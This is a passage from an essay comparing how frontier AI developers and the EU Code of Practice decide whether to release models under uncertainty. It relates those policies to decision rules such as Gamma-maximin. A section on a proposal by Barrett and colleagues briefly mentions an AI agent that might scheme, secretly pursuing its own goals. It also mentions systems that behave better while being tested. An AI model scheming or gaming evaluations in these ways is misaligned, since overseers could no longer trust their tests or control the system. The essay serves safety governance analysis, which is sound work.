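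Developers partly improvised these decisions. Written rules should make it easier to predict how a developer will decide, because the developer has to commit before it knows the result.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires a developer that signs to define what would make each serious risk acceptable. The developer must apply those criteria with a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the model's capabilities, the tests and the safeguards, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

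OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet this code and a California law. The framework covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It sorts capabilities into tiers. In biology, for example, a tier 2 model can help a novice create a known threat, and a tier 3 model can help an expert develop a new one. OpenAI treats the capabilities it brings out in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk. When it deploys a model, it records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification.

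The decision then depends on the size of the margin. Suppose the company in the release example accepts any *p* up to 0.10 and has a best guess of 0.071. With a margin of 0.02, it compares 0.091 with 0.10 and releases the system, as it would on its best guess alone. With a margin of 0.179, enough to reach the top of its interval, it compares 0.25 with 0.10 and withholds the system, as Gamma-maximin recommends. The Code calls for a margin that is appropriate to the risk, and OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins." Both phrases are compatible with either margin. OpenAI also says that it uses "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and such a judgment is compatible with any of the rules.

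A rule about acceptable risk also differs from all three decision rules in not weighing benefits. If a safe release were worth 400 instead of 100, full release would be worth 400 − 1300*p*, which is at least 75 throughout the interval. All three rules would then prefer it to withholding, but a company with a fixed limit of 0.10 and a margin reaching 0.25 would still withhold. Such a fixed limit resembles the stricter forms of the precautionary principle. A developer chooses its own criteria and could set a higher limit for a more useful model, but it would then be weighing benefits without showing how.

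OpenAI still bases its approach on its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it is now rewriting. Under the framework, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The burden of proof is on those who want to deploy, but the leaders who decide whether they have met it also run the business.

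Competition makes holding back dangerous. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, while promising to stay more protective than the rival. The company has recently proposed a different answer to the same problem, in which all frontier developers would show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of agreed capability thresholds. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or what would count as passing.

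Google DeepMind's promises are less explicit. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes the company's plan to have corporate governance bodies review and approve a response when a model reaches an "alert threshold," a warning level for dangerous capabilities. When the company introduced its framework in 2024, it said that a mitigation plan should consider the overall balance of benefits and risks, which is closer to an expected value calculation than anything in OpenAI's frameworks. It did not say whether to use a best guess or a bad case when weighing them. An early comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that every policy it covered set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate.

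Under Anthropic's current policy on delay, the burden of proof depends on what the company knows about its rivals and is heaviest when the company clearly leads them.

| Rules | Who has the burden of proof? | How is unmeasured uncertainty treated? | Do benefits count? | Does the risk of withholding count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Through a safety margin of unstated size | Not in the decision about acceptable risk | Not in that decision |
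| OpenAI | The developer, judged by its own leaders | A threshold counts as crossed if OpenAI cannot rule it out | Not openly | Yes, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | The developer, judged by its own governance bodies | Through early warning levels | Yes, in general terms | Not stated separately |
| Anthropic | The developer if it clearly leads, otherwise much less so | Doubt about danger favors caution, but doubt about rivals favors going ahead | Not in the conditions for delay | Yes, because careless rivals might set the pace |

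### Understanding as part of the decision

All of these procedures produce documents that a leader can approve without understanding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think this danger is growing because developers work under time pressure and AI can now write a coherent safety case that no person has thought through. Their August paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, proposes that the decision-maker's understanding be demonstrated and checked.

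The method has two parts. The first is a shared record of why the available understanding is good enough. The record must show that the safety argument is coherent, rests on evidence and agrees with outside knowledge, or explain why it does not. It must also list the argument's "felicitous falsehoods," the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are false but true enough for the purpose. The release example, for instance, divides all systems into "safe" and "dangerous." This simplification is true enough for comparing decision rules, but probably not for an actual release, where the possible harms range from fraud to extinction.

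The second part is a personal statement by the decision-maker. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each of these, they must show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The worry was that the agent might scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals of its own. They found that checking the decision-maker's understanding led them to change the system's design and the safety argument as well as the decision. They also applied the method to a much more uncertain case, the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds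 It, Everyone Dies*, which rests largely on theoretical evidence. They have not yet tried their tests of understanding on real decision-makers, so it isn't known whether the tests can distinguish a leader who understands from one who has prepared well.

The proposal does not favor any of the three decision rules, but it addresses the credal set that they all take as given. A leader can apply any of the rules mechanically to a range such as "0.02 to 0.08", but one who knows that the range assumes the safety test catches 80 percent of dangerous systems will also know to widen it when evidence appears that systems behave better while being tested. The list of things not understood helps with known gaps but less with unawareness.

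Barrett and colleagues hold that without enough understanding of a system, neither deploying it nor withholding it is justified. If nobody understands a very advanced system well enough, their method therefore doesn't determine whether to release it, unless it is combined with something else, such as a default against release.

### Cases and rules compared

Given the available evidence, maximality would often permit both releasing a model and holding it back. No developer has announced that conclusion. A company has little to gain from doing so, and the phrase "holistic judgment" may sometimes conceal it.

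| Decision or rule | What stayed ambiguous | Closest rule | Why the match is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold | Gamma-maximin | Cheap safeguards are best under almost any rule |
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | How much attackers would gain compared with defenders | Gamma-maximin, if withholding is also dangerous | Minimax regret and most best guesses agree |
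| General release of Claude Fable 5 | How often the safeguards would fail | Cannot tell | Anthropic gave no probability of failure |
| OpenAI's September pause | How many other weaknesses the containment had | Gamma-maximin | A short pause is cheap, and OpenAI gave no range for the risk on resuming |
| OpenAI's veto for senior reviewers | Which reviewer is right | Gamma-maximin over their opinions | Reviewers may not compare expected values |
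| Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress | How large the speed-up will be | Best guess | Redactions hide most of the key evidence |
| EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's governance framework | The risk left after safeguards | Best guess with a small margin, Gamma-maximin with a large one | Neither gives the size of the margin |
| Anthropic's current policy on delay | What rivals will do | Gamma-maximin, with a dangerous baseline | Maximality would often permit the same choice |
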